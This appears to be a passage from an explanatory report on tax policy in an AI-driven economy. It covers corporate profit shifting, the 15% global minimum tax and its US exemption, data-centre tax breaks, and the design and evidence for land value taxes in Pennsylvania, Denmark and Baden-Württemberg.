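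Since the measure failed, there will be no receipts to compare with the forecasts. Forbes's figures for 31 December 2026 will show how large the tax base would have been on the valuation date, but not how much tax the state could have collected from it.

The disagreement over income tax is the easiest to resolve. Boll and colleagues recommend that California's tax agency match its own records to lists of billionaires, as researchers have done with federal returns, and publish totals without naming anyone. The same records could show how much tax the billionaires reported to have left used to pay, and whether they filed as non-residents for 2026. If the agency disputed any claims of non-residence, the outcome would help show how hard it is to leave California in a few weeks.

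What the people who left do next will also provide some evidence on whether such departures last. The measure's defeat removed the immediate threat and left the constitutional limit in place, so those who left only because of this tax have less reason to stay away. If Page and the others return within a few years, the assumption of permanent losses will look much weaker. If they stay away, the evidence will be harder to interpret, because they may have wanted to move anyway or may expect another attempt.

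## Taxing corporate profit and investment that can move abroad

When a billionaire moves abroad, the country loses their tax payments, but a company can cut its tax bill there without anyone leaving, because it can move its investment, reported profits and legal home separately.

Suppose a software company earns $100 million in a country that taxes profit at 25%, so it owes $25 million. If it closes its offices and hires abroad, it moves *real investment*, and the country also loses the tax on wages. The company could instead use *profit shifting*, which doesn't require moving any employees. It could transfer its patents to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% rate and pay that subsidiary $80 million a year to use them. It would then owe $5 million at home and $4 million abroad. Tax offices require related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, but a unique patent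 or AI model has no comparable market price. The company could also move its *ownership*, by changing the legal home of its parent company or selling itself to a foreign group. That changes which government can tax the group's worldwide income, even if the offices and patents stay where they are.

A policy that stops one kind of movement may do nothing about another. Letting companies write off equipment immediately attracts factories, for example, but the tax a company saves by shifting $80 million of profit abroad on paper depends on the gap between the two countries' tax rates.

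### Who pays when capital can leave

A small country cannot affect what investors earn in the rest of the world. If they can get 5% elsewhere and the country taxes profit at 20%, a project there has to earn 5%/(1 − 0.20), or 6.25%, before tax. Investors don't build projects that earn less, and owners don't replace machines that wear out. Capital leaves until what remains is scarce enough to earn 6.25%. Investors still get 5% after tax, so the cost falls on whatever cannot leave, mainly workers and land.

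Albrecht's argument about savers who insist on a fixed return has the same logic, except that here investors can invest somewhere else instead of saving less.

The table shows this calculation for an invented country with output of $100 billion, Cobb-Douglas production, no rents and no land, so workers receive all the income that capital doesn't.

| | Capital share 35% | Capital share 70% |
|---|---|---|
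| Capital that leaves | 29% | 52% |
| Fall in wages and output | 11% | 41% |
| Tax raised, $ billion | 6.2 | 8.3 |
| Wages lost, $ billion | 7.4 | 12.2 |

Workers lose $1.19 for each dollar of tax in the first column and $1.46 in the second. A falling labour share therefore makes the tax worse for the workers who remain. If landowners received half of the income that doesn't go to capital, they would bear half of the loss, and their share of the loss would grow as wages shrank further.

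The argument is weaker for large countries, because enough capital leaves them to push down returns elsewhere. It also covers only the normal return. A shop that earns 12% because its customers live nearby keeps 9.6% after a 20% tax and stays open. But a company that could earn 12% anywhere because it holds a patent would move to a country with a 10% rate, where it would keep 10.8%. A tax on rent does not stop the activity, but it can change where the activity happens unless tax rates are about the same in every likely location.

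### Rates fell, but revenue did not

Corporate tax rates fell for decades, partly because countries competed for mobile companies. The average statutory rate was 40.2% in 1980 and 23.6% in 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, which favours low business taxes. Average rates have now stopped falling. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026), which covers a different set of countries, gives an average of 28.0% in 2000 and 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026. In 2025, eight countries raised their top rate and five cut it.

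Countries came to rely more on corporate tax even as they cut rates, partly because they also removed deductions and other reliefs. In low-income countries, corporate tax revenue grew from 0.8% of GDP in 2000 to 3.1% in 2023, close to the 3.6% in high-income countries. Large multinationals paid 44.5% of corporate tax in the 60 jurisdictions with suitable data, so much of this revenue depends on companies that can shift profits abroad.

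The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated that companies shifted $1 trillion of profit to tax havens in 2022, which cost governments almost 10% of their corporate tax revenue, according to Agence Europe. American multinationals accounted for about 40% of the shifting. The Windfall Trust cites studies in which about 40% of all corporate profits move offshore. That share is hard to reconcile with a 10% loss of revenue, so it probably refers only to the profits that multinationals earn outside their home countries.

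Companies still report more profit in low-tax hubs than their staff and sales there would suggest. The OECD finds that this mismatch has risen slightly in recent years but remains below its earlier peaks, though high inflation in 2023 may have distorted the data.

### How the 15% minimum tax works

In 2021 more than 140 countries agreed on a minimum tax, known as Pillar Two, to limit how much companies gain by shifting profits. It covers groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15% in every country where they operate.

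For each country, the group divides the tax it paid there by its profit there to get its effective rate. It then subtracts an allowance for real activity from the profit. In 2026 the allowance is 9.4% of payroll plus 7.4% of the value of tangible assets such as buildings and machines, according to the British schedule, *Transitional relief for substance-based income exclusion* (2023). Both percentages will fall to 5% by 2033. The group owes a top-up on the rest:

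top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − allowance)

The next table applies this to three invented subsidiaries in different countries. Each earns €100 million and has paid €5 million in tax, an effective rate of 5%. Amounts are in millions of euros.

| Subsidiary | Payroll | Tangible assets | Allowance | Top-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent holder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Factory | 50 | 200 | 19.5 | 8.1 |
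| Data centre | 10 | 1,500 | 111.9 | 0 |

The data centre owes nothing because its allowance exceeds its profit. If both percentages were 5%, it would owe about €2.5 million. The allowance resembles an exemption for the normal return on buildings and machines, so the minimum tax falls mostly on rents and on profit from patents and software.

Three rules determine who collects the top-up tax, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. The country where the profit arises can charge it first. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and other countries where the group operates can collect whatever is still missing. A tax haven that refuses to charge the tax may therefore just lose the revenue to another country. Of the 18 countries with corporate tax rates below 15%, nine had a local top-up tax by 2025, according to the Tax Foundation. Six of the 15 places with no general corporate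 tax also had one, including Bermuda and Jersey but not the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands.

If the country with the 5% rate in the software example charged a local top-up tax, the company would pay $12 million there instead of $4 million. Shifting $80 million of profit would then save it $8 million a year instead of $16 million. Some incentive to shift profit would remain until the two countries charged the same rate.

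### The exemption for American groups

In January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement for groups with a parent company in the United States. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, these groups can choose to owe nothing under the parent-country rule or the backstop, anywhere in the world. Local top-ups still apply to them, and the full rules still cover their profits from 2024 and 2025.

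The justification is that the United States already has its own minimum taxes on large companies' domestic and foreign profits. Other countries can apply for the same treatment if their tax systems meet similar conditions, including a statutory rate of at least 20%. Only the United States qualified at the start of 2026. The OECD has promised to review the arrangement by 2029, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

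The exemption weakens the reason for havens to charge a local top-up. If a haven doesn't tax an American group's profit, no other country can now collect the missing amount under Pillar Two, though the United States may tax some of it under its own rules. The agreement tries to prevent havens from taking advantage of this by disqualifying any local top-up that exempts American groups, which would expose the haven's other companies to top-ups abroad. The United States must also credit local top-ups against its own tax on the same terms as other foreign taxes, so American groups gain less by avoiding them.

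Mayer Brown says it is not yet clear whether some foreign groups will move their parent company to the United States to get the exemption. A group does not qualify if it only adds an American company in the middle of its structure.

### What the minimum tax has raised

The global minimum tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion ($90 billion to $124 billion) in 2024, its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue, Thomas reported for Reuters in July 2026. The OECD had earlier forecast $155 billion to $192 billion a year. The first year understates what the rules can collect, because the EU's backstop rule started only at the end of 2024, and Bermuda, Jersey, the United Arab Emirates and several other low-tax places introduced their local top-ups in 2025.

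The OECD (2026) now expects corporate tax revenue to rise by 3.2% to 5.4% a year in the long run, with the American exemption included. On 2024 receipts, that would be roughly $120 billion to $200 billion a year. It also expects profit shifting to fall by 22.6% to 44.6%. These are model estimates, and the width of the second range shows how uncertain they are.

Low-tax countries receive much of the top-up tax because they have the first claim on it. Ireland, whose ordinary rate is 12.5%, expects to raise €5 billion from its top-up in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). If the companies there already pay about 12.5%, the top-up adds about 2.5 percentage points, so €3 billion implies that they book some €120 billion of profit a year in Ireland beyond their allowances.

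Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, collects press reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. The head of Guernsey's treasury said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were relocating because of the tax. Andrew Leahey, a law professor Speck quotes, proposes judging the tax by whether companies pay more tax overall and gain less from shifting profits. By that test, the tax could succeed even if havens receive windfalls.

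There is less evidence about investment. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax*, an OECD working paper, compares groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. Effective tax rates rose for the groups above the threshold, with no statistically significant fall in investment or jobs. But companies plan large projects years ahead, so one year of data is not enough to rule out a response. Groups close to the threshold may also behave differently from Apple or Google.

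Adam Michel of the Cato Institute expects the damage to come later. In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026), he applies recent research on how taxes affect investment to the working paper's estimate that effective rates rose by 1.7 percentage points, and gets a fall in investment of about 8%. That is a large response. If a country's ordinary rate rose from 20% to 21.7%, the pre-tax return a project needs to earn 5% after tax would rise only from 6.25% to 6.39%, or about 2%. Michel's calculation also treats the top-up like an ordinary increase in the tax rate, although he notes that physical investment currently enlarges the allowance. His estimate is a better guide to a minimum tax without the allowance, and his warning about the planned cuts to the allowance is reasonable.

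Governments can also compete in ways that the minimum tax permits. According to KPMG (2026), immediate write-offs usually don't trigger a top-up tax because the rules ignore most timing differences. Since 2026, companies can also keep the benefit of many tax credits for spending or production, up to a limit based on their payroll and tangible assets in the country. A country that can no longer attract a factory with a 5% tax rate can offer a credit instead.

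### Tax breaks for data centres

AI companies need both trained models and data centres. A company can assign ownership of a trained model to a subsidiary almost anywhere, but a data centre needs land, permits and a great deal of electricity, and is tied to a place once built. American states have mostly competed to tax data centres less, even though they seem easy to tax because they can't move.

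About 38 to 40 states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax (Robinson, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). The exemptions have cost much more than legislators expected. The figures in the table come from Bloomberg Government, except for the higher Georgia figure, which comes from AutoInformed's summary of a 2026 report by Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns against these tax breaks.

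| State | Earlier yearly cost or forecast | Recent yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | about $100 million | $1.6 billion |
| Texas | $130 million | over $1 billion |
| Georgia | $10 million | $625 million to $2.5 billion |
| Illinois | $10 million | $370 million |

Texas projects that its sales tax exemption for data centers will cost more than $3 billion in its 2028-29 budget. When lawmakers created the exemption 13 years ago, they expected it to cost at most $14 million in a two-year budget, according to Gainey (2026), in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*. Fourteen states don't disclose what their exemptions cost, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026), so there is no reliable national total. The cost recurs because owners replace servers every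 few years. At an illustrative 6% sales tax, exempting $1 billion of servers that are replaced every five years would cost a state $60 million each time.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that exempting data centre equipment from sales tax is not a subsidy, because states almost always exempt business equipment. The principle is sound, since a sales tax is meant to fall on consumers and taxing a company's machines adds a hidden tax to whatever it sells. But states usually require a project to reach a minimum size to qualify (Fortune, 2026), and a rule meant only to avoid taxing business purchases would have no reason to exclude small data centres.

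Support for data centres' tax exemptions has weakened. Virginia's legislature ended its 2026 regular session without a budget because of a dispute over its exemption, and Ohio's governor imposed a moratorium on new ones. Virginia then introduced the first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use but kept the exemption, according to Taylor (2026) in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*. Collins (2026) reports in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* that repealing exemptions could add 7% or more to the cost of new projects.

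Whether repealing the exemption raises money depends on how many projects go elsewhere. Suppose a data centre would pay $60 million in sales tax without the exemption and pays $40 million in other state and local taxes. If a fraction f of projects leave, the state gains an average of $60 million × (1 − f) and loses $40 million × f for each project it would have had, so it comes out ahead if fewer than 60% leave. The break-even share is higher in a state where data centres pay less in other taxes.

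### Is computing capacity more mobile than a factory?

Before it is built, a data centre is probably more mobile than most older kinds of capital. A cement works has to be near its customers because cement is heavy, but a data centre can send its output by cable. Some services need a fast connection and some customers want their data kept in their own country, but companies can train models almost anywhere with enough power.

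A data center's building and power connection stay in place after construction, but its servers wear out quickly. If the servers last five years, their owner replaces about a fifth of them each year and can choose where to put the new ones. The owner of a factory that lasts 30 years makes that choice for about a thirtieth of it each year. A tax increase could therefore shrink a state's stock of servers much faster than its stock of factories.

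Scarce electricity, by contrast, can keep investment in place. Suppose a $10 billion data centre would earn $2 billion a year, and repealing a tax break adds $700 million to its cost. If moving to another state meant waiting six months longer for power, the developer would lose $1 billion in earnings, so it would do better to stay and pay the tax. In effect, the site with available power earns a rent, and the tax takes part of it. This advantage would fade if other places built power plants faster.

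Washington state may provide evidence about servers, the most mobile part of this capital. Its legislature has ended the tax exemption for replacement servers, and the governor's office expects the change to raise $60 million a year. Receipts will fall short of that if owners move their servers out of the state instead of replacing them there. Bastani and Waldenström note that governments may have to coordinate their taxes if AI and automation make it easier for capital to move between countries.

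The minimum tax is better suited to profits from AI models and patents than to profits from data centres. A company could train a model in Virginia, assign it to an Irish subsidiary and sell access to it in France. The subsidiary would have almost no staff or machines to claim an allowance for, so the top-up would apply to nearly all of its profit. However, many of the leading AI companies are American, and only local top-ups now apply to them.

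### Taxing companies where their customers are

Customers move less readily than patents or servers. Pillar One relies on this and would give customers' countries a quarter of the largest companies' residual profit, but the proposal has stalled. Countries have asked the OECD for a plan to continue its work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

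*State of Tax Justice 2025* (2025), from the campaign group Tax Justice Network, proposes a more radical version that would treat each multinational as a single company and divide its worldwide profit among countries according to where it has employees and sales. A payment for a patent from one subsidiary to another would then have no effect on tax. If a group earned $10 billion, and a country had 10% of its workers and 20% of its sales, weighting the two equally would let that country tax 15% of the profit, or $1.5 billion, at its own rate.

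The formula works poorly for highly automated companies. If the group has only 2,000 employees and half of its profit is taxed where they work, each employee adds $2.5 million to that country's share of taxable profit. Moving a single job from a country with a 25% rate to one with a 15% rate would then save the group $250,000 a year. A formula based on sales alone would avoid this problem, but countries that produce for export would lose revenue.

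Governments are discussing the idea in talks on a United Nations tax convention. The Tax Justice Network's *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026) estimates the possible gain at $394 billion and criticises the EU and Britain for opposing the change. The Tax Justice Network supports the plan, and its estimate depends on which formula countries choose.

A **destination-based cash-flow tax** goes further by also exempting the normal return. Companies deduct all their domestic purchases and wages immediately, as with the cash-flow tax described earlier. They pay no tax on exports and can't deduct imports. Suppose a French subsidiary sells €100 million of AI subscriptions to French customers, pays its French staff €10 million and pays its foreign parent €80 million for the model. An ordinary corporate tax applies to €10 million of profit. The destination-based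 tax applies to €90 million, wherever the parent has put the model. A company that ran a data centre in France only for foreign customers would pay nothing and would get a refund for its French equipment and wages, so the tax would give it no reason to move the data centre abroad.

The tax is equivalent to a value added tax combined with a wage subsidy at the same rate. Its base therefore grows when labour's share of income falls, which makes it well suited to an economy in which AI replaces workers. Suppose an economy has output of 100, investment of 30 and wages of 60, ignoring government and trade imbalances. The tax base is output minus investment and wages, or 10. If wages fall to 30 and nothing else changes, the base rises to 40, and a 20% tax raises 8 instead of 2.

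The difficulties of a destination-based cash flow tax, which taxes imports and exempts exports, are practical. Profitable exporters would be owed large refunds, which are unpopular and attract fraud. The exchange rate should rise enough to cancel the effect on trade, but importers would face heavy losses if it rose slowly. World trade rules allow countries to exempt exports from a value added tax, but they might not allow it for a tax that also lets companies deduct wages. Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed such a tax in 2016 and dropped it the following year, after retailers and other importers opposed it.

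### A higher minimum for the largest companies

The Windfall Trust would build on the existing agreements instead. It proposes raising the global minimum rate for the largest and most profitable companies over time, perhaps to 25%, while each country sets its own rates for smaller firms. It would also raise the share of residual profit that goes to customers' countries from 25% to as much as 50%. For the firm in the earlier example, which has $20 billion of residual profit, customers' countries could then tax $10 billion instead of $5 billion.

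The proposal suits an economy in which a few AI companies earn large rents, because the allowance for real activity would shield much of the normal return from the tax. The Windfall Trust acknowledges that companies might split up to stay below the thresholds, and that corporate tax can distort investment. Progressive rates also suit companies less well than people, because a large company may earn modest profits relative to its capital and belong partly to ordinary workers' pension funds, while a small one may earn large rents for a single owner. A tax on profit above a normal return would target rents more directly than one based on size.

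The Windfall Trust roughly estimates that a 25% tax would raise at least $400 billion of extra revenue a year. It scaled this up from the OECD's old forecast for the 15% rate. Scaling up the first year's receipts in the same way gives about $250 billion, and using the OECD's new long-run range gives about $280 billion to $460 billion. None of these figures allows for the stronger incentive to avoid a 25% tax.

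### If large countries stay out

A higher minimum tax would be harder to sustain without the United States than the present one. Suppose a group earns $10 billion a year in countries that tax it at 15%, and other governments raise the minimum to 25%. If those countries kept their rates at 15%, a European parent would owe up to $1 billion in extra tax at home, while an exempt American parent would owe none. The European group would have a strong reason to move its legal home to the United States or sell itself to an American rival. If the low-tax countries instead raised their local top-up taxes to bring the total rate to 25%, both groups would pay, but those countries would risk losing American investment.

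Critics disagree about how much the present exemption costs. The Tax Justice Network's *OECD collapse will lock in countries’ tax losses to US firms* argues that it makes permanent the revenue losses other countries suffer when American companies shift profits. Michel replies that American groups already paid a minimum tax at home. He concludes that exempting them has not materially weakened the system, because removing them from the sample in the OECD working paper increased the estimated effect on tax rates. That finding supports his view for 2024, when the full rules still applied to American groups, but it cannot show how they will behave now that the backstop has gone.

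Michel also argues that countries could have raised similar revenue without a global agreement by taxing their own multinationals, as the United States does. Tax rates did rise most for multinationals whose home country taxed their low-taxed foreign profits. But a country that does this alone gives its companies a reason to move their headquarters, which the backstop was meant to prevent.

A country with few corporate headquarters has better options at home. It can charge a local top-up on every large group that books profit there, including American ones, and it can tax sales to its own customers. Neither tax needs cooperation from the parent company's government, but both could provoke retaliation. The US Congress considered extra taxes on foreign multinationals in 2025, and Mayer Brown notes that adopting the American exemption promptly makes Congress less likely to return to them.

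## Designing a land value tax and checking that it works

A *land value tax* is a recurring tax on the value of a site without its buildings. The bill depends on what the site would be worth in its most profitable permitted use, so leaving a plot empty does not reduce it. Companies can move investment, profits and headquarters to another country, but they cannot move land, and whoever owns it owes the tax even if they live abroad.

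### Why the tax does not shrink the supply of land

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that landlords often receive ground rent without any effort, so taxing it would not discourage industry. In 1879 the American writer Henry George proposed that governments collect land rent instead of other taxes, while owners kept control of their sites and buildings. He argued that people have a right to what they make and that nobody made the land. Supporters still argue that land value comes largely from social and economic changes around a site, not from its owner's work, as *A Land Value Tax for Wales?* (Goodwin-Hawkins, 2026) describes. A new railway station, for example, raises the value of nearby plots whatever their owners do.

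Because the supply of land is fixed, the earlier incidence formula implies that the landowner bears the whole tax. A landlord who already charges the most that tenants will pay can't add the tax to the rent. A tax on buildings, however, raises rents because developers build less.

This reasoning fails if the tax bill depends on how the owner uses the site, or if the tax exceeds the rent, which would lead owners to abandon their land.

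### What the tax does to the price

For a site whose rent stays constant:

price = yearly rent / (interest rate + tax rate)

The table applies this to a site that earns $10,000 a year when the interest rate is 5%.

| Tax rate on the price | Price of the site | Tax per year | Share of rent taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 2% | $143,000 | $2,860 | 29% |
| 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
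| 20% | $40,000 | $8,000 | 80% |

The fall in price is called *capitalisation*. Someone who buys the site after the government introduces a 2% tax pays $143,000 and keeps $7,140 a year after tax. This is a 5% return, so the buyer is no worse off than with an untaxed site. The person who owned the site on the day of the announcement loses $57,000, the present value of all the future tax.

A forecaster who applied the 2% rate to the old price would expect $4,000 a year, 40% more than the tax would raise. Raising the rate always increases revenue from a correctly valued site, but each additional percentage point adds less than the one before.

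If buyers expect the rent to grow, the growth rate is subtracted from the denominator. With rent growing at 2% a year, the same site sells for $333,000 untaxed and $125,000 with a 5% annual tax on its price. The tax is then $6,250 a year, or 62.5% of the current rent. A tax on land prices therefore takes more from a site whose rent is expected to grow than from one with the same current rent and no expected growth, while a 50% tax on the rent itself would take $5,000 from either.

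In 1977 the economist Martin Feldstein argued that landowners do not bear the whole tax. In his model, people save for old age by buying land or machines. When the tax makes land cheaper, they put more of their savings into machines, which raises wages and lowers the return on capital. The lower return then raises the price of land. If the interest rate fell from 5% to 4.75%, the site with a 2% tax would sell for $148,000 instead of $143,000.

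*Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus* (Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues, 2021) reviews the replies to Feldstein's argument. Guillermo Calvo and colleagues showed in 1979 that the effect Feldstein described disappears if people care about their children's welfare, leave bequests and get the tax revenue back. Jonathan Eaton found in 1988 that in a small open economy the extra savings go abroad, so output does not rise. Feldstein's effect changes who pays the tax, but it is hardly an objection to the tax, since it makes workers better off.

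### Separating the site from the building

Most land has a building on it, and buyers pay one price for both. The best evidence of the land's share is the sale price of an empty plot nearby. Where empty plots are scarce, sales of buildings that are then demolished also help. If a developer pays $400,000 for an old house and spends $20,000 to tear it down, the bare site was worth about $420,000 to her.

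Assessors extend this evidence to other plots with a statistical model. A simple one is:

property price = p_S × (1 − δ × age) × floor area + p_L × plot area

Here p_S is the price of a square metre of new building, δ is the yearly loss of value with age, and p_L is the price of a square metre of land. Suppose two identical houses on one street sell for $300,000 with a 300 m² plot and $340,000 with a 500 m² plot. The model then values land at $200 per square metre. This is probably too low, because the land a house stands on is worth more than extra garden. The model would then count some land value as building value.

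South Korea shows how to value land on a national scale. Each year more than 1,000 appraisers value about 500,000 plots, or 1% to 2% of the total, and officials value the rest by comparison. Owners can appeal. Since 2006 estate agents have had to report actual sale prices, which the government can use to check the valuations. The sale prices imply that the country's land is worth 25% to 40% more than its taxable value, even after statisticians reduce the sales-based figure by a tenth. A higher tax rate would make up for a uniform gap, but if the gap varies between districts, owners in those where it is smaller pay more than their share.

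A common shortcut for valuing land is to subtract the cost of constructing the building from the price of the whole property. Kumhof and colleagues explain the problem with an example from a 2012 study. Two neighbouring sites would each sell for $100,000 if empty, and each has a building that cost $100,000. The first building suits its site, and the property is worth $200,000. The second is the wrong kind of building, and the property is worth $150,000. Subtracting construction costs values the second site at $50,000, so the owner who uses land badly pays half as much tax as the neighbour. Valuing the land first and treating the building as the remainder avoids this. The United States and Denmark stopped publishing certain land estimates because this kind of subtraction had produced negative land values.

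The opposite error, counting a building's value as land, does more harm to construction. Suppose an owner adds a $50,000 extension that is missing from the assessor's records. The property sells for $50,000 more, and under the subtraction method the whole increase is counted as land value. At a 2% rate the owner owes another $1,000 a year, so an extension that had to return 5% now has to return 7%. An assessor can detect this error by checking whether assessed land values rise after building work, or whether plots with larger buildings have higher assessed land values per square metre than neighbouring plots.

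Assessed values also go out of date. Denmark limited how fast taxable land values could rise each year, so owners in some municipalities paid less than the official rate, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Housing Taxation Agreement Stabilises House Prices* (2017). Denmark then left its assessments unchanged from 2011 until the 2020s while it built a new system. Dividing the tax paid in each district by recent sale prices there reveals the problem, since the ratio falls where prices have risen fastest.

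Britain never finished its first valuation. A 1910 law introduced a 20% tax on increases in land value, payable when land changed hands, so officials had to value all the land in the country. They were still working on it when the First World War began, and the government dropped the tax in 1920.

### Setting the rate

To take a share s of a constant rent when the interest rate is r, the government needs a rate of:

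tax rate = s × r / (1 − s)

At 5% interest, taking half the rent requires a 5% tax, and taking 90% requires a 45% tax.

Higher tax rates also require more accurate valuations. The tax exceeds the rent once an assessor overvalues the site by more than the interest rate divided by the tax rate. At 5% interest, that threshold is 250% with a 2% tax, 100% with a 5% tax and only 25% with a 20% tax. If the tax rate is too high for the quality of the valuations, the first signs would be unpaid bills and abandoned plots, especially those with old buildings that are expensive to demolish. Kumhof and colleagues advise against driving the price of land towards zero, partly because owners have something to lose by abandoning a site that is still worth money.

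### Phasing the tax in

Kumhof and colleagues propose raising the American tax on land from about 0.55% to 5.55% over 20 years while cutting taxes on labour and capital income. A gradual increase protects an owner's cash flow more than her wealth. Suppose a government announces that a new tax on the $200,000 site will rise by a quarter of a percentage point a year until it reaches 5% in the twentieth year. Buyers anticipate the later increases, so the price drops at once to about $132,000, compared with $100,000 under an immediate 5% tax. The first year's bill is only $330, instead of $5,000.

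If the owner of this site owes $150,000 at 5%, her debt exceeds the value of the land as soon as the government announces the tax. At first she can still pay the $7,500 of yearly interest from her rent, but by the tenth year the tax is about $2,760, which leaves her only $7,240. She needs to have repaid some of the loan by then. Banks would lend less against land, which Kumhof and colleagues consider an advantage.

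A phase-in also gives opponents 20 years to stop it. The price of empty plots just after the announcement shows whether buyers expect the schedule to hold. If the price barely changes, they may expect a repeal, or someone other than the owner may be bearing the tax.

### Owners with land but little cash

A retired person with a small pension may own a house on valuable land. If the land is worth $100,000 and the tax is 2%, she owes $2,000 a year. The government could let her defer the tax until she sells or dies. After 15 years at 4% interest, the debt would be about $40,000. The government eventually gets its money, but families dislike deferral because heirs inherit the debt. Danish pensioners can get a subsidised loan to pay the tax. Ireland lets people spread its property tax over the year through deductions from wages or pensions, which makes the bills easier to manage but doesn't reduce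 them.

Another option is to limit the tax to a percentage of income. But this would also help rich landowners who report little income, for the same reasons that billionaires can pay little income tax. Exempting a fixed amount of land value per person is harder to exploit, but the government loses revenue from people who could easily pay. To see whether the relief is enough, officials can track late payments and forced sales among older owners.

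### Pennsylvania: more tax on land, less on buildings

Pennsylvania allows some of its cities to tax land at a higher rate than buildings. In 1979 and 1980 Pittsburgh raised its rate on land to more than five times its rate on buildings, and construction in the following decade grew far more than in other cities of the region. In a 1997 study, Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab concluded that a shortage of commercial space was a main cause of this growth. They thought the land tax helped by letting the city avoid raising other taxes that would have held back development.

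Kumhof and colleagues cite a study of Pennsylvania municipalities by Florenz Plassmann and Nicolaus Tideman, who is also one of Kumhof's coauthors. Annual construction was on average 16.8% higher for each percentage point by which the tax rate on land exceeded the rate on buildings. Some of this large effect may reflect differences between the places that chose to tax land at a higher rate and those that didn't. The estimate also doesn't separate the effect of taxing land from the effect of taxing buildings less. The lower tax on buildings is the more likely cause, since a developer who builds a $1 million building saves $10,000 a year for each point cut from the building rate.

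Pittsburgh returned to a single rate in 2001, after a reassessment raised many owners' land values sharply.

### Denmark: two studies of one reform

Danish municipalities have had to tax land since 1926. A reform in 2007 merged 270 municipalities into 98, and each merged municipality needed a single land tax rate. Some owners' rates rose and others' fell for reasons unrelated to their local housing market, so the reform is a good test of whether house prices reflect the tax.

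*Land Taxes and Housing Prices* (Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou, 2017) uses 211,209 sales of single-family homes between 2001 and 2008 to study a Danish reform that changed land tax rates. The rate rose by an average of 0.34 percentage points in 139 areas and fell by an average of 0.26 in 105. A tax increase equal to 0.1% of a home's value lowered its price by about 4.3%, which is the full value of all future payments of that increase at an interest rate of 2.3%. Danish government bonds paid about that much after inflation, and mortgages cost 3.5%, so Høj and colleagues concluded that existing owners bore the whole tax.

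Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), by contrast, found in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation* that the tax had no effect on home prices. They compared repeated sales of the same homes up to 2019 in neighbouring Danish towns that had merged, and predicted each town's tax change from 1995 tax rates and populations. If prices fully reflected the tax, a yearly increase equal to 0.1% of a home's value would lower its price by 2.9%, given the 3.4% return on Danish housing. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than about 1.25%.

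Nielsson and colleagues reproduced the earlier result with similar methods, but it disappeared when they excluded holiday homes and controlled for the number in each area. Prices in areas with many holiday homes followed a different trend around the time of the reform. Their study is more convincing because it explains the earlier result and follows the same homes for longer.

It is harder to say who pays instead. Danish rent rules let many landlords pass tax increases on to tenants, which Nielsson and colleagues suggest as one explanation. But they also found no effect among single-family homes, most of which are owner-occupied, so rent rules can't fully explain the result. The tax changes were also small. In the first study's data, a typical one was worth about 1,000 kroner a year, less than $200, on a home that cost 1.55 million kroner. Buyers may not have noticed changes this small, but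 they would probably notice a tax that took half of land rent.

If buyers overlook the tax, owners can escape future bills by selling, and the next owner pays the tax on top of a price that hasn't fallen to reflect it. In areas where the tax rose, the share of homeowners who were older fell, but existing owners were no more likely to sell, so Nielsson and colleagues infer that older buyers avoided those areas.

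The evidence on construction supports the theory better. Over nine years, a one-point increase in the predicted tax rate changed the total area of housing by less than one percentage point in either direction. It didn't speed up building on empty plots, although some of George's followers expect a land tax to do so. Together with the results from Pennsylvania, this suggests that a land tax has little effect on construction by itself, and that the gain comes from removing the building taxes it replaces.

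### Baden-Württemberg: a land-only tax in court

In 2018 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the property values behind the country's property tax because they no longer reflected differences in market value, according to PwC's *Grundsteuer B nach dem Landesgrundsteuergesetz Baden-Württemberg ist verfassungsmäßig* (2024). The state of Baden-Württemberg replaced them with a formula that ignores buildings:

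taxable value = plot area × official land value per square metre

Local committees of valuers set the official value for each zone. The state applies a rate 30% lower to plots used mainly for housing, and updates the values every seven years. The tax took effect in January 2025.

On 20 May 2026 the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, upheld Baden-Württemberg's property tax law and ruled against the plaintiffs in two cases (*Landesgrundsteuergesetz Baden-Württemberg ist nicht verfassungswidrig*, 2026). One plaintiff owned a long, narrow plot of about 1,100 m² in Karlsruhe, where the official value was €510 per square metre. The local committee had advised applying the full value only to the first 40 metres from the front and a third of it to the garden behind. She calculated €430,000 on that basis, but the tax office applied €510 to the whole plot and got €565,000. In the other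 case, a couple in Stuttgart wanted their €607,000 valuation reduced by 7% because of traffic noise.

The court accepted rough values because officials have to assess so many plots. It also held that the state could leave buildings out of the tax, since public services mostly raise the value of land, while a building's value depends mainly on what its owner invested. Owners can submit an appraisal at their own expense if it is more than 30% below the official value. The Karlsruhe owner's appraisal of €361,000 was 36% below the official figure, but she submitted it too late for the court to consider.

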